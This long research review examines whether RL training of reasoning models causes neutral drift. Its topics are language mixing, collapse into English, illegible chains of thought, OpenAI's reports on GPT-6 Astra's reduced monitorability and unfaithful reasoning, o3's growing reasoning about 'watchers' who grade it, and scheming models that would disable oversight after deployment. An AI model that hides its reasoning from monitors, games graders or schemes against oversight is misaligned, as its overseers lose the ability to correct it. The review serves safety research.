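Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked internal features across 13 checkpoints of GRPO training on mathematics. They used one sparse autoencoder for all the checkpoints, so each feature meant the same thing throughout. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, most of the substantial change occurred in roughly ten features, and the change was larger in later layers. The features that became more active corresponded to arithmetic symbols, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps. Some that became less active corresponded to the objects and units in the problem.

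Selection can easily explain these changes. When the researchers artificially activated the strengthened features in the starting model, the share of answers in the required format rose from 9% to 60%, compared with 53% after RL. The share that were both correct and properly formatted rose from 5% to 19%, compared with 17.5% after RL. Correctness regardless of format changed much less. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps, so the formatting was in place well before most of the slower improvement in reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that RLVR changes a model's final output distribution but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

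However, a method that looks for the largest changes is not well suited to finding drift. The sparse autoencoder keeps only the strongest features for each input, and the researchers trained it on activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The method could easily miss a slow change in how the model phrases the middle of its reasoning.

*Sparse but Critical* compares the next-token probabilities of RL-trained models with those of their starting model, Qwen2.5-32B, at each position in the RL-trained models' responses. The probabilities were almost identical at more than 98% of positions for a model trained with SimpleRL, a conservative method, and at more than 83% for one trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and allows larger increases in probability. Supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at considerably more positions.

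Many of the changes that did occur were important for accuracy. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens in the starting model's responses with tokens from the SimpleRL model raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from about 8% to 25%, as high as the SimpleRL model's own accuracy. Replacing around 5% of the tokens in the SimpleRL model's responses with tokens from the starting model removed the whole improvement. DAPO needed more replacements, and it changed more positions, so more of its changes could have had no effect on accuracy.

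These results are hard to reconcile with large neutral drift across most of a model's writing, but they don't rule out drift in rare habits. Suppose the probability of a Chinese word rises from 0.1% to 1% at every position. A 1,000-token response would then contain about ten Chinese words instead of one, which any reader would notice. Yet on the measure used in *Sparse but Critical*, the divergence at each position would be only about 0.002 out of a maximum of 0.69. *Sparse but Critical* counts anything below 0.01 as low, and its main analysis leaves out the least likely tokens, so it might miss the change entirely.

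### Longer training and ordinary rewards

Most of these training runs lasted a few hundred steps, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero had 10,400 updates. A steady bias accumulates faster than random shifts, so it matters more in a longer run. Suppose 300 updates typically shift a trait by 0.1 logits at random and by 0.02 logits through a bias such as clipping. A handful of runs would be too few to detect the bias. After 10,400 updates with the same settings, the random shift would be about 0.6 logits and the bias about 0.7. Short experiments can therefore miss a bias that would be as large as the random shift in a full training run. The SPAR project's failure to produce useful gibberish is also weak evidence about long runs, and even weaker evidence about much larger models.

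The small number of seeds is another limitation. Sullivan and Koller ran five per model, and few of the experiments here clearly used more. GRPO results rose on one seed and fell on another, so even the average direction of change under random rewards remains uncertain.

Random rewards probably also exaggerate drift because, unlike rewards for correct answers, they don't select against changes that make the model less accurate. If clear writing helps a model keep track of a long calculation, for example, training on correct answers should preserve some of that clarity. A trait that drifts under random rewards may therefore remain stable in normal training. High sampling temperatures probably exaggerate drift too, because they fill the rollouts with tokens that the model would almost never produce otherwise.

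## Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero and later models

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training left ample room for unusual writing habits. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had learned mostly from Chinese and English text, and DeepSeek skipped the supervised fine-tuning that usually teaches a model to keep to one language. DeepSeek also deliberately left the content of the reasoning unconstrained to see what RL would produce. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's reasoning was hard to read and occasionally mixed the two languages. It suggests that the bilingual training text may have caused the mixing. That would explain how the model could write in both languages, but not why it switched between them in the middle of a solution.

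### How DeepSeek reduced the mixing

DeepSeek trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, from the same base. It first fine-tuned the base on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It then ran RL with an added language-consistency reward,

R_language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought),

which it added directly to the reward for correct answers. From the resulting model it collected about 600,000 reasoning samples for another round of fine-tuning, leaving out those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. A final RL stage kept the language reward. A jumble of English words would earn that reward in full, so it discourages mixing but does little for readability in general.

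On prompts that the model always solves, the language reward selects strongly against even slight mixing, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When 5% of a response to an English prompt is Chinese, the response loses only 0.05 of reward, compared with 1 for a wrong answer. But suppose all eight responses to a prompt are correct, seven are entirely in English and the eighth contains some Chinese. Every advantage would be zero without the language reward, but with it the eighth response has an advantage of −√7 ≈ −2.65, whether 2% or 50% of its words are Chinese.

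DeepSeek tested the language consistency reward on a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Language consistency gradually declined during RL without the reward but stayed stable with it. Adding the reward left mathematics performance comparable and made coding performance slightly worse. *DeepSeek-R1* shows these results as training curves and doesn't quantify the drop in coding performance. It doesn't mention repeating either run, so a slight difference on one coding benchmark could be due to chance.

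Comparing the full-size models reveals little about how language consistency affects accuracy, because their training differs in many other ways. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 77.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 59.0% after training on the first supervised examples, 74.0% after RL with the language reward, and 79.8% in the finished model. DeepSeek attributes the initial drop to the small number of supervised examples. On CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.8%, compared with 88.1% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

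### Holding a model to one language

If mixing were neutral, preventing it should not change accuracy. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, tested this with QwQ-32B-Preview, another model trained by RLVR. It mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese versions of the MATH-500 problems, but in only 0.6% of its answers to the English versions. Blocking English words during generation lowered accuracy on the Chinese problems by a statistically significant 5.6 percentage points, from about 91%. But the same restriction improved accuracy on 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance examination.

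Mixing therefore seems to affect this model's success, though not always for the better. However, blocking an English word the model was about to write forces it to continue with something less likely, which might do damage unrelated to language, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A useful control would block equally likely Chinese words. DeepSeek's experiment avoids this problem because the model could adapt during training, and its performance in mathematics hardly suffered.

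Li and colleagues also examined single language switches by generating the rest of a solution with and without each one. In the exam problems, 76% of 2,670 switches did not affect whether the answer was correct, 14% turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 10% did the reverse. The researchers had forced some of these switches. Changing any word can change the rest of a long solution, so many of the helpful and harmful cases may be accidental.

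These figures don't show that the habit as a whole is neutral, even if most single switches are. In a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, selection would outweigh chance even if the net benefit were very small. Mixing also includes several behaviours that may relate to reward differently. QwQ-32B-Preview often used an English word where it was shorter or more precise, such as "undefined", which takes one token where the Chinese equivalents take two. It also sometimes switched entirely to English when it was stuck, and often failed anyway. Selection could favour the first behaviour while acting against the second.

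For evidence from RL itself, the researchers examined checkpoints of Tina-Open-RS1, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. The share of its responses that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 100% by step 1,800. Mixed responses had a higher average score than unmixed ones at four of the five checkpoints that had both kinds (0.66 against 0.41 at step 600, for example). Selection would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. Judging by the percentages, each checkpoint seems to have had only 64 responses, in which case most of the gaps in score are smaller than two standard errors. The averages also appear to combine responses to different problems, whereas GRPO compares responses to the same problem.

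When Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it mixed languages in 10.9% of its answers to Chinese prompts and in none to English prompts. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 27.1% of its answers to Chinese prompts, despite its language reward. The researchers suggest that this conflict with DeepSeek's account may come from their use of greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and so hides switches that a model makes only occasionally. DeepSeek-R1-Zero still wrote a larger share of its tokens in the other language, 0.82% compared with 0.38% for DeepSeek-R1.

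### Reasoning that reverts to English

RL can also make a model respond entirely in a language other than the prompt's. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), a revised version of *Cross-lingual Collapse*, used GRPO to train three small models on GSM8K problems translated into five languages, rewarding only correct answers. The table shows the share of words in the intended language after training and, in brackets, the accuracy gain in percentage points.

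| Language of the problems | OLMo-2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.3% (+34.3) | 94.1% (+7.4) | 92.9% (+1.3) |
| Japanese | 2.3% (+45.4) | 96.4% (+6.6) | 95.8% (+7.5) |
| Korean | 14.3% (+39.9) | 82.4% (+14.5) | 94.3% (+3.5) |
| Thai | 1.4% (+27.2) | 84.1% (+16.3) | 8.3% (+31.7) |
| Ukrainian | 0.3% (+37.8) | 0.3% (+17.1) | 99.3% (+4.9) |

In seven of the 15 cases, the model abandoned the intended language, always for English. OLMo, which had learned almost entirely from English text, made this switch in every language. In all seven cases, the intended language had made up at least three-quarters of the words before reinforcement learning.

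Chance is a very poor explanation for this. In Llama's Ukrainian run, the fall from over 80% to 0.3% is a shift of about seven logits. Undirected drift also wouldn't lead to the same language seven times. GRPO's tendency to favour what is already common doesn't explain it either, because Ukrainian was far more common than English at the start of that run.

The models most likely switched to English because reasoning in it produced more correct answers. In Llama's Ukrainian run, the switch happened abruptly between about steps 100 and 250, as accuracy rose sharply. Before RL, a larger OLMo model with 7 billion parameters solved 35.8% of GSM8K problems in English but not in Chinese, and 3.1% in Chinese but not in English. After RL on the Chinese versions, it reasoned almost entirely in English, and the share it could solve only in English had fallen to 9.9%. Much of its improvement on Chinese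 problems therefore seems to come from applying an ability it already had in English.

Harder problems made the switch more likely. Qwen still used 94.0% Korean words after 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K, but only 14.5% when the researchers added a harder set of problems. Its accuracy on Korean MATH-500 was 46.7% with the harder problems and 27.1% without them. Supervised fine-tuning on both sets, with solutions in Korean, kept the reasoning 96.8% Korean, but accuracy on MATH-500 was only 30.9%.

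Usefulness doesn't explain every case. Llama improved by 16.3 points on Thai problems while still reasoning in Thai, almost as much as it gained on Ukrainian problems by switching to English. It isn't clear why it switched in only one case. Chance may have played a part, because training can reinforce English reasoning only once the model samples some. When the researchers lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 in the Ukrainian experiment, 81% of the words stayed Ukrainian. They don't report repeating any of these runs with different seeds, so it is unknown whether Llama would switch every time.

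They also tried a language-consistency reward like DeepSeek's, with a weight of 0.5. It kept 81.6% of Llama's words in Ukrainian but reduced accuracy from 70.9% to 62.5%, which erased about half of the gain from RL. Discarding rollouts that were mostly English gave a similar result. Sullivan and Koller's theorem about capping drift allows for such a drop, but a simpler explanation is that a small Llama model is worse at mathematics in Ukrainian. DeepSeek's smaller drop in accuracy fits this explanation, since its models knew both Chinese and English well.

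### A strong language or a mixture

Reasoning in English may help a model even if mixing languages does not. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* by restricting which scripts three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 could use while reasoning about logic puzzles in six languages. With Hindi puzzles, forcing the models to reason in Latin script improved accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms, and forcing them to use Hindi's own script gave the worst results. With English, French and Chinese puzzles, restricting the models to the prompt's script worked about as well as no restriction.

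Allowing both Latin and Chinese script was no better than allowing only one of them. This suggests that the benefit comes from reasoning in a language the model handles well, and that switching between two such languages adds little. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that a model did worse when restricted to Chinese, though the models and tasks were different.

Wang and colleagues looked for an internal cause with the logit lens, a method that shows which word each layer of a network would predict if it were the last. With Hindi prompts, the distilled 70-billion-parameter model's layers mostly predicted words in Latin script, and Hindi script appeared only in the final layers. Across puzzle difficulties, the scripts in the layers correlated with the scripts in the written reasoning at between 0.72 and 0.996. This fits the idea that the model works largely in English and has to convert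 its reasoning into Hindi. But the correlations are weak evidence of what caused the switching, because there were only seven difficulty levels and a layer would be expected to predict English when the model is about to write an English word.

Language mixing can also spread through supervised fine-tuning alone. On average, the distilled models mixed languages more than the models they started from.

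### Choosing the language through the reward

Newer work has tried to control the reasoning language directly. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) compared a reward for reasoning in English with one for reasoning in the language of the prompt. Among models trained on one language, those given the English reward used English in 90.7% of rollouts, and those given the prompt-language reward used the training language in 94.9%. When training covered many languages, reasoning in English was 6.6 points more accurate. The method works only if the starting model sometimes uses the desired language.

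In the same experiment, models rewarded for reasoning in their one training language also reasoned in it about half the time when the prompt was in a language that RL had not covered, though nothing had rewarded that combination. Similarly, OpenAI's goblins spread to conversations where the reward for playfulness did not apply.

*LANG* (2026) found the familiar trade-off in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where a prompting method raised language consistency on one benchmark from 23.3% to 85.1% but lowered accuracy by 11.3%. The paper's own method combines a language reward with hints in the prompt's language, and reportedly achieves near-perfect consistency without lowering accuracy. If other models show the same result, some of the accuracy loss in earlier experiments came from how they enforced the language.

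A language reward can even select for mixing when it is combined with another reward. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) describes M-Thinker, an earlier method that gives a reward only if the reasoning and answer pass an automatic language check. M-Thinker also uses another model to reward reasoning according to how well it matches the trained model's own English reasoning. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that this training often produced poor text in the target language, with many English and Chinese words but enough of the target language to pass the check.

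### Which explanation fits

Language mixing might spread because it is useful, because the base model tends toward languages it knows well, or by chance. The table compares each explanation's predictions with the results so far.

| Test | Useful | Pull of the base model | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the model to one language | Accuracy falls | No clear effect | No effect | Fell on some tasks, rose or held steady on others |
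| Train on harder problems | More switching | More, if responses get longer | No effect | More switching |
| Compare the direction across models | Toward the language that works best | Toward the language dominant in the base model | No shared direction | Toward English in all seven collapses |
| Give random rewards on translated problems | No shift to English | Shift to English | Small shifts either way | Untested |
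| Repeat DeepSeek-R1-Zero with new seeds | Similar shifts | Similar shifts | Scattered shifts | Untested |

A model usually reasons best in the language that dominated its original training, so it is hard to tell whether it shifts to that language because it is more useful or because the base model already favours it. Selection probably causes the collapse into English, with the base model determining which language is selected. Training with random rewards on Ukrainian problems would be a good test, because reasoning in English would no longer lead to higher rewards.

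DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a different case because it mixed two languages that its base model knew well. Neither language may have had much advantage over the other, so chance could have had more influence. DeepSeek describes only one run of this model, and none of these studies repeats it with other seeds. DeepSeek estimates that the run cost about $202,000 in computing, so five more would cost about $1 million.

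If DeepSeek kept the 5.3 million rollouts from the original run, it could look for selection with much less compute by checking whether mixed-language rollouts had higher advantages than single-language rollouts for the same problem. The correlation between language mixing and advantage would have a sampling error of about 0.0004. Selection begins to outweigh chance at roughly that size of correlation, so a correlation several times larger would be easy to detect.

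## Illegible reasoning in released models

Some released models have produced reasoning that nobody can follow, whereas anyone who knows both English and Chinese can follow reasoning that mixes the two. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) quotes DeepSeek-R1 writing "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one" while working on a chemistry problem, before giving a readable answer. At least some text like this seems to have come from the servers that ran the model rather than from its training, although it looks like a natural candidate for neutral drift because it is hard to see how it could help.

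Illegible reasoning is different from unfaithful reasoning, which misrepresents how the model reached its answer. If a model copies its answer from a hint and then writes a fluent derivation that doesn't mention the hint, its reasoning is legible but unfaithful. Garbled text could in principle be a faithful record of what the model did, even if no one can read it.

### Jose's survey of 14 models

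Jose tested 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, after removing the answer choices to make the questions harder. The ten reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3-235B and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o graded the reasoning on a scale that starts at 1 for clear text, with 3 for somewhat condensed text. Jose considered anything above 5 difficult to monitor. The line about Mom came from a passage that scored 8.

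Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible reasoning, and all of them returned to readable text for the final answer. The beginning of a chain of thought was usually clear, and later parts were much more likely to be garbled. Harder questions also led to less legible reasoning, even after Jose adjusted for length. Model size made little difference.

DeepSeek-V3 almost never wrote illegible text. Jose took this as a sign that RL caused the illegibility, since DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share its base model. But DeepSeek-V3 isn't primarily a reasoning model, and if it wrote shorter responses, it was less likely to reach the length at which the other models' text became garbled.

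The Claude models are some evidence that a model can reason well and stay readable. Jose cautions that they gained less from writing a chain of thought than other leading models did, so they may have had less RLVR for long reasoning. The evidence from Qwen3 is also hard to interpret, because its developers fine-tuned it on clean reasoning twice, once after a stage of RL.

### Whether the illegible text helps

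To find out whether QwQ used its illegible reasoning, Jose divided each chain of thought into chunks of about 5,000 characters and cut it off where a chunk first scored 6 or more. He gave the remaining text back to the model and made it answer immediately. (When he let the model continue reasoning, it very often wrote at least as much again.) QwQ did much worse with the shortened text than with the full chain of thought.

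Jose's post describes the result as a 36% increase in incorrect answers, and his paper's abstract as a 53% drop in accuracy. Both can be true because the first figure is relative to the initial share of wrong answers and the second to the initial share of right answers. If about 40% of the answers were right at first, a 53% drop would leave about 19% right. The share of wrong answers would then rise from about 60% to 81%, an increase of about 35%. The actual shares may differ, because the grader also marked some answers as partially correct.

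A commenter objected that the cut also removes useful reasoning that comes after the first illegible passage. For example, a model might add four numbers correctly but keep inserting the word "marinade" between the steps. The word contributes nothing, but stopping the model at the first "marinade" would remove the rest of the sum. Jose repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters and got similar results. Smaller chunks locate the start of the gibberish more precisely, but the cut still removes everything after it. A useful control would be to cut readable chains of thought at similar points and measure how much accuracy falls.

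A better test would remove only the illegible words and then fine-tune the model on the edited reasoning, so that it could adapt to their absence. One commenter was 90% confident that this would reduce performance by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger drop for models whose reasoning is as garbled as OpenAI o3's, but he never ran the experiment.

Jose also sampled 100 responses per question from QwQ and calculated the correlation between legibility and correctness. It was positive for some questions and negative for others, and averaged 0.061. This is good evidence that illegible reasoning was not much better or worse than legible reasoning.

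But a correlation of 0.061 is too large for legibility to be a neutral trait. By the earlier threshold, selection would outweigh chance after about 1/0.061² ≈ 270 rollouts, roughly half of one update in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. The correlation in the finished QwQ may differ from the one during training, and length could explain it. Another commenter gave QwQ complete chains of thought that it had written earlier. It answered correctly more often with the more illegible ones, but the effect disappeared after the commenter controlled for length.

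### The same model on a different host

DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1's weights, so any company can run the model on its own servers. Jose accessed it through OpenRouter, which passes requests to such companies, and Targon hosted the model for his main DeepSeek-R1 results. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran the same code with a different host, Novita. As in Jose's run, the model answered 100 questions three times each and GPT-4o graded the reasoning.

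| | Targon (Jose) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No response from Novita scored above 5, and nostalgebraist found none of them illegible in any meaningful sense. (The Targon percentages come from nostalgebraist's analysis of Jose's data. Jose's paper gives 29.4% for the most illegible group, a figure the rerun could not reproduce from the same data.)

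Jose had suspected that the hosts with readable output were running a compressed version of the model. But as far as nostalgebraist could tell, Targon and Novita both used the same 8-bit precision. The accuracy figures are stronger evidence against Jose's suspicion. On the questions where Targon's reasoning had been most garbled, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's, and a copy damaged by compression is unlikely to answer more questions correctly than an intact one. The most likely explanation is that Targon had set up the model incorrectly.

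A small fault in serving could plausibly produce text that gets worse as it goes on. If the fault occasionally makes the model write an unlikely word, that word stays in the context and makes further odd words more likely. Such a fault is a weaker explanation for the readable final answers, since nostalgebraist had seen badly configured hosts garble answers as well as reasoning. RL may have made DeepSeek-R1's reasoning more sensitive to such faults than its answers are, but nobody has tested this.

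A fault that occurs after training can't be neutral drift. The comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 is therefore weak evidence about the effects of RL unless the same properly configured host served both models. In his reply, Jose agreed that faulty hosts had contaminated his results and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. He said he should have compared the model's performance on different hosts before he chose one. He still thought the truncation test was interesting, and expected the QwQ results to depend less on the host.

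*What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a post from April 2026, supports him on that point. It reports another attempt to repeat the survey, which again found no garbled reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 but did reproduce QwQ's high scores. GPT-4o gave Jose's original responses much the same scores as before, so a change in the grader can't explain the difference for DeepSeek-R1.

However, QwQ's scores may not measure illegibility very well. When other models graded the same responses with the same instructions, their scores differed considerably. GPT-4o tended to give worse scores to reasoning that contained a lot of Chinese, although GPT-4o-mini judged almost all the foreign-language passages to be coherent in context. GPT-4o also gave worse scores when QwQ's reasoning kept changing direction, which can be tiresome to read but isn't gibberish.

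This is another problem for the truncation test. If some chunks that scored 6 or more contained sensible reasoning in Chinese, cutting them would lower accuracy even if real gibberish was useless. The near-zero correlation is also hard to interpret, because it combines garbled text, language mixing and backtracking, which may relate to success in different ways.

### "Watchers", "marinade" and "disclaim"

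OpenAI's models provide better evidence of illegible reasoning because OpenAI runs them itself, which rules out a badly configured outside host as the cause. OpenAI doesn't publish the models' full chains of thought, so the evidence comes from researchers with special access.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, published a study that included examples of o3's reasoning. According to The Decoder, words such as "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" appeared far more often in o3's reasoning than in ordinary web text. Some unusual words had a fairly stable meaning. "Watchers" often referred to human overseers, and "fudge" and "cunning" seemed to be associated with breaking rules. But "illusions" and "overshadow" changed meaning from one passage to another.

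METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, also found many uses of "marinade" in GPT-5's reasoning and couldn't tell what the word meant. If OpenAI had trained o3 and GPT-5 independently, we would not expect undirected drift to produce the same strange word in both. But GPT-5 may have started from o3 or been trained on its outputs, and could then have inherited a usage that arose in o3 by chance.

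In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI tracked some of these words across checkpoints from a stage of o3's RL training that was meant to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first but became more common as training went on, and more often referred to whoever or whatever might be checking the model's work. This resembles the semantic drift that Lazaridou and colleagues observed, in which a speaker gave an ordinary word a new meaning.

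The model's reasoning about how it might be graded or monitored increased at the same time, which could explain the change in vocabulary. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think such reasoning helps earn reward in many situations. They also found that it became more common in one test where the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase there. Selection could therefore have favoured thinking about graders, and chance may explain why the model called them "watchers". Comparing several runs from the same starting model would help test this, because the topic should become more common in each run while the words differ.

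"Disclaim" and "illusions" are harder to explain this way because they often appear in degenerate passages with no clear topic. A late checkpoint from the same stage of RL already wrote phrases such as "parted of conversation", but reportedly didn't repeat "disclaim" and "illusions" to the same extreme degree as the finished model. Some of the degeneration may therefore have come from later training, which included supervised fine-tuning, rather than from RL on tasks with a verifiable answer.

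### Artefact, vestige or code

Jose considers three explanations for illegible reasoning. It may be a training artefact, meaning a useless by-product of unstable RL. It may consist of vestigial tokens, which training reinforced because they appeared in successful rollouts. Or it may be a hidden code (steganography) that lets the model reason in a way people can't read.

A hidden code would be a case of selection, because it would persist by being useful. The evidence is mostly against a hidden code. If one were more efficient than English, illegible responses should be correct more often than legible ones to the same question, but in QwQ the two were correct almost equally often. DeepSeek-R1 also got more answers right on the host where its reasoning was readable. Jose replied that illegible reasoning could be better than no reasoning and still worse than legible reasoning. That is possible,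 but selection should then favour legible reasoning whenever the model samples both kinds.

Of the three explanations, a training artefact is the closest to neutral drift, though it need not be drift. If sampling noise made meaningless words more common and they had no association with reward, that would be neutral drift. If large updates damaged the model's command of English, the change would instead be a side effect of training and might take the same direction in every run, like the "camping camping" messages from the picture-describing agents. Jose argues that the illegible text is not an artefact because accuracy fell when he removed it, but this argument is weak given the problems with the truncation test.

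Caleb Biddulph, who introduced the term "vestigial tokens", explained in a comment on Jose's post that he meant tokens of no use to the finished model. They might have been useful earlier in training, or they might never have been useful and have spread through incidental correlations with reward. Tokens that were once useful spread by selection, even if they later became neutral. Tokens that were never useful spread by neutral drift if they happened to appear in a few successful batches, or by hitchhiking if they tended to accompany correct answers throughout training.

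Jose uses the term more broadly, to include tokens that carry no reasoning but trigger useful computation in the model. Selection would favour such tokens. Biddulph thinks that removing familiar tokens may simply confuse a model. He pointed to an earlier experiment in which the performance of a model that decided loan applications fell from 99.5% to 81.3% when it had to answer without its usual reasoning. He attributed the fall to the unfamiliar format. QwQ's results could have a similar cause.

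Jose favours the explanation that the illegible tokens are vestigial. Some research has found that a minority of tokens matter most in a chain of thought, often because they move the model from one line of reasoning to the next. Ignoring the 80% of tokens the model was most certain about can even improve RL. Jose suggests that strong RL concentrates on the important tokens and neglects the text around them, which might then become illegible.

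Drift is a poor explanation for a sudden passage of random words, even in that neglected text. A model has little uncertainty about these tokens, and chance changes a behaviour most slowly when one option is almost certain. Drift could easily change which of several plausible connecting words a model uses. Sampling at a high temperature would make random words more likely, as it did when researchers induced gibberish in small models.

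Jose's finding that harder questions lead to less legible reasoning does little to distinguish between the explanations. A trait can be more common on hard questions and still be neutral, as long as responses to the same question succeed equally often with and without it.

### Shorter reasoning and GPT-6 Astra

The newest examples are clipped rather than garbled. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Willison, 2026) quotes an example from Panfilov and colleagues in which GPT-5.5 is designing a web page: "Need app.css truncated. Need maybe not need. We'll replace entire app.css." A programmer can follow most of this, although the model drops many of the words that make English easy to read.

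Selection is a plausible cause of this style. Leaving out "the" saves a token, so clipped reasoning would earn more reward if OpenAI penalized length, or if longer responses ran into a limit before they reached an answer. OpenAI hasn't said whether either was true of its training. Penalties for missing a length target produced no useful shorthand in the SPAR project's small models, but a larger model might be able to leave out more words without losing track of its reasoning.

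Brief reasoning can be hard to follow even when each sentence makes sense. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a coherent chain of thought may skip steps that only a strong model can fill in. It proposes measuring how well weaker models can finish a task when they see part of the reasoning. Sullivan and Koller's experiment similarly tested whether other models could guess the answer. Across 85,000 chains of thought from 12 reasoning models, those from the most accurate and most efficient models helped weaker models least. This suggests legibility may decline as models improve, though a comparison of finished models can't show whether RL caused the difference.

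OpenAI reported a related decline when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a monitor, here another model, can use a model's chain of thought or other records to work out what the model did, for example whether a hint influenced its answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought that leave out the evidence a monitor needs. Some were empty or nearly empty. The gap between the two models mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in unrelated text, which is further reason to doubt the hidden-code explanation, at least for this model.

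In two groups of tests, however, Astra remained less monitorable even when it wrote more. One involved destructive actions, and the other involved health questions that included a patient's opinion. A change to the prompt affected Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. The reasoning was unfaithful rather than illegible, because the monitor could read it but couldn't tell from it what had influenced the answer.

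Astra can also control the style of its reasoning much better than its predecessors. OpenAI told the models to follow instructions in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Astra's ability increased during RL training, unlike that of previous models. OpenAI is fairly confident that the increase did not come from any significant direct grading of the chain of thought, which could teach models to hide their reasoning.

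OpenAI observed that the increase in control coincided with a greater ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) argues that improved capability can't fully explain the fall in monitorability, because the fall was larger than earlier trends would suggest. It points to possible changes in Astra's original training data and to recurrent depth, a technique that reuses some of a model's layers to do more computation before it writes each token. OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain the increase in control. Outsiders can't easily check this because they don't have the training runs or unpublished checkpoints.

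Neutral drift seems unlikely to explain Astra's shorter reasoning. If the model can do more of the work before it writes anything, it needs fewer written steps, so the shortening is probably a side effect of an ability that RL rewards. But that ability could make drift more likely in the reasoning that remains. Garbling a written calculation lowers the reward only if the model needs the calculation to reach the right answer, so the wording can change freely when the model would get the answer right anyway.

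## Whether harmful dispositions can drift

If the wording of a model's reasoning can drift when it doesn't affect the answer, the model's dispositions might drift too. A disposition is a tendency to act a certain way in a given situation, such as refusing to help with a weapon or switching off monitoring software when nobody seems to be watching. A correct answer to a mathematics problem earns the same reward whether or not the model has either tendency. Some harmful aims likewise earn the same reward as harmless ones, so some researchers worry that training could leave a model with harmful aims that nobody intended and that reward wouldn't remove. But this is a weak reason to expect harmful aims to arise by chance.

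### Goals that earn the same reward

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the "behavioral selection model", which predicts an AI's motivations based on whether they would lead to behaviour that training reinforces. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of them, describes several motivations that would lead to such behaviour equally well. An AI might want reward for its own sake. It might be a schemer, which wants long-term power and earns reward only to reach deployment with its goal intact. Or it might have a mix of narrower aims, such as flattering users, that happen to earn reward.

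All of these AIs would behave in much the same way during training, so reward couldn't favour one over another. After training they could behave very differently, because a schemer might try to disable oversight once it had the chance. The schemer's long-term goal could be almost anything. The author doesn't claim that goals drift, though, and cautions that the account leaves out an AI's own reflection, which might be the main influence on its motivations.

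The philosopher Joe Carlsmith comes closer to describing drift in *The goal-guarding hypothesis (Section 2.3.1.1 of "Scheming AIs")*. He examines the idea that a schemer could protect its goal from training by earning as much reward as possible. Under what he calls the crystallization hypothesis, the goal would then stop changing because altering it couldn't increase the reward any further.

Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the objection that a scheming model's goal could "float around" among all the goals that would motivate scheming. Suppose a model behaves well in training so that it can later escape and make as many paperclips as possible. A model with the goal of making staples would have the same reason to behave well and would earn the same reward, so reward would not stop training from replacing the first goal with the second.

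A model that expected its goals to drift during training would have less reason to scheme. If it wants paperclips but the deployed model will want staples, behaving well now does little to get more paperclips made. Carlsmith guesses that such a model wouldn't scheme at all unless its different possible versions found some way to cooperate. It might still scheme if it expected only a small change, such as from wanting paperclips to wanting blue paperclips.

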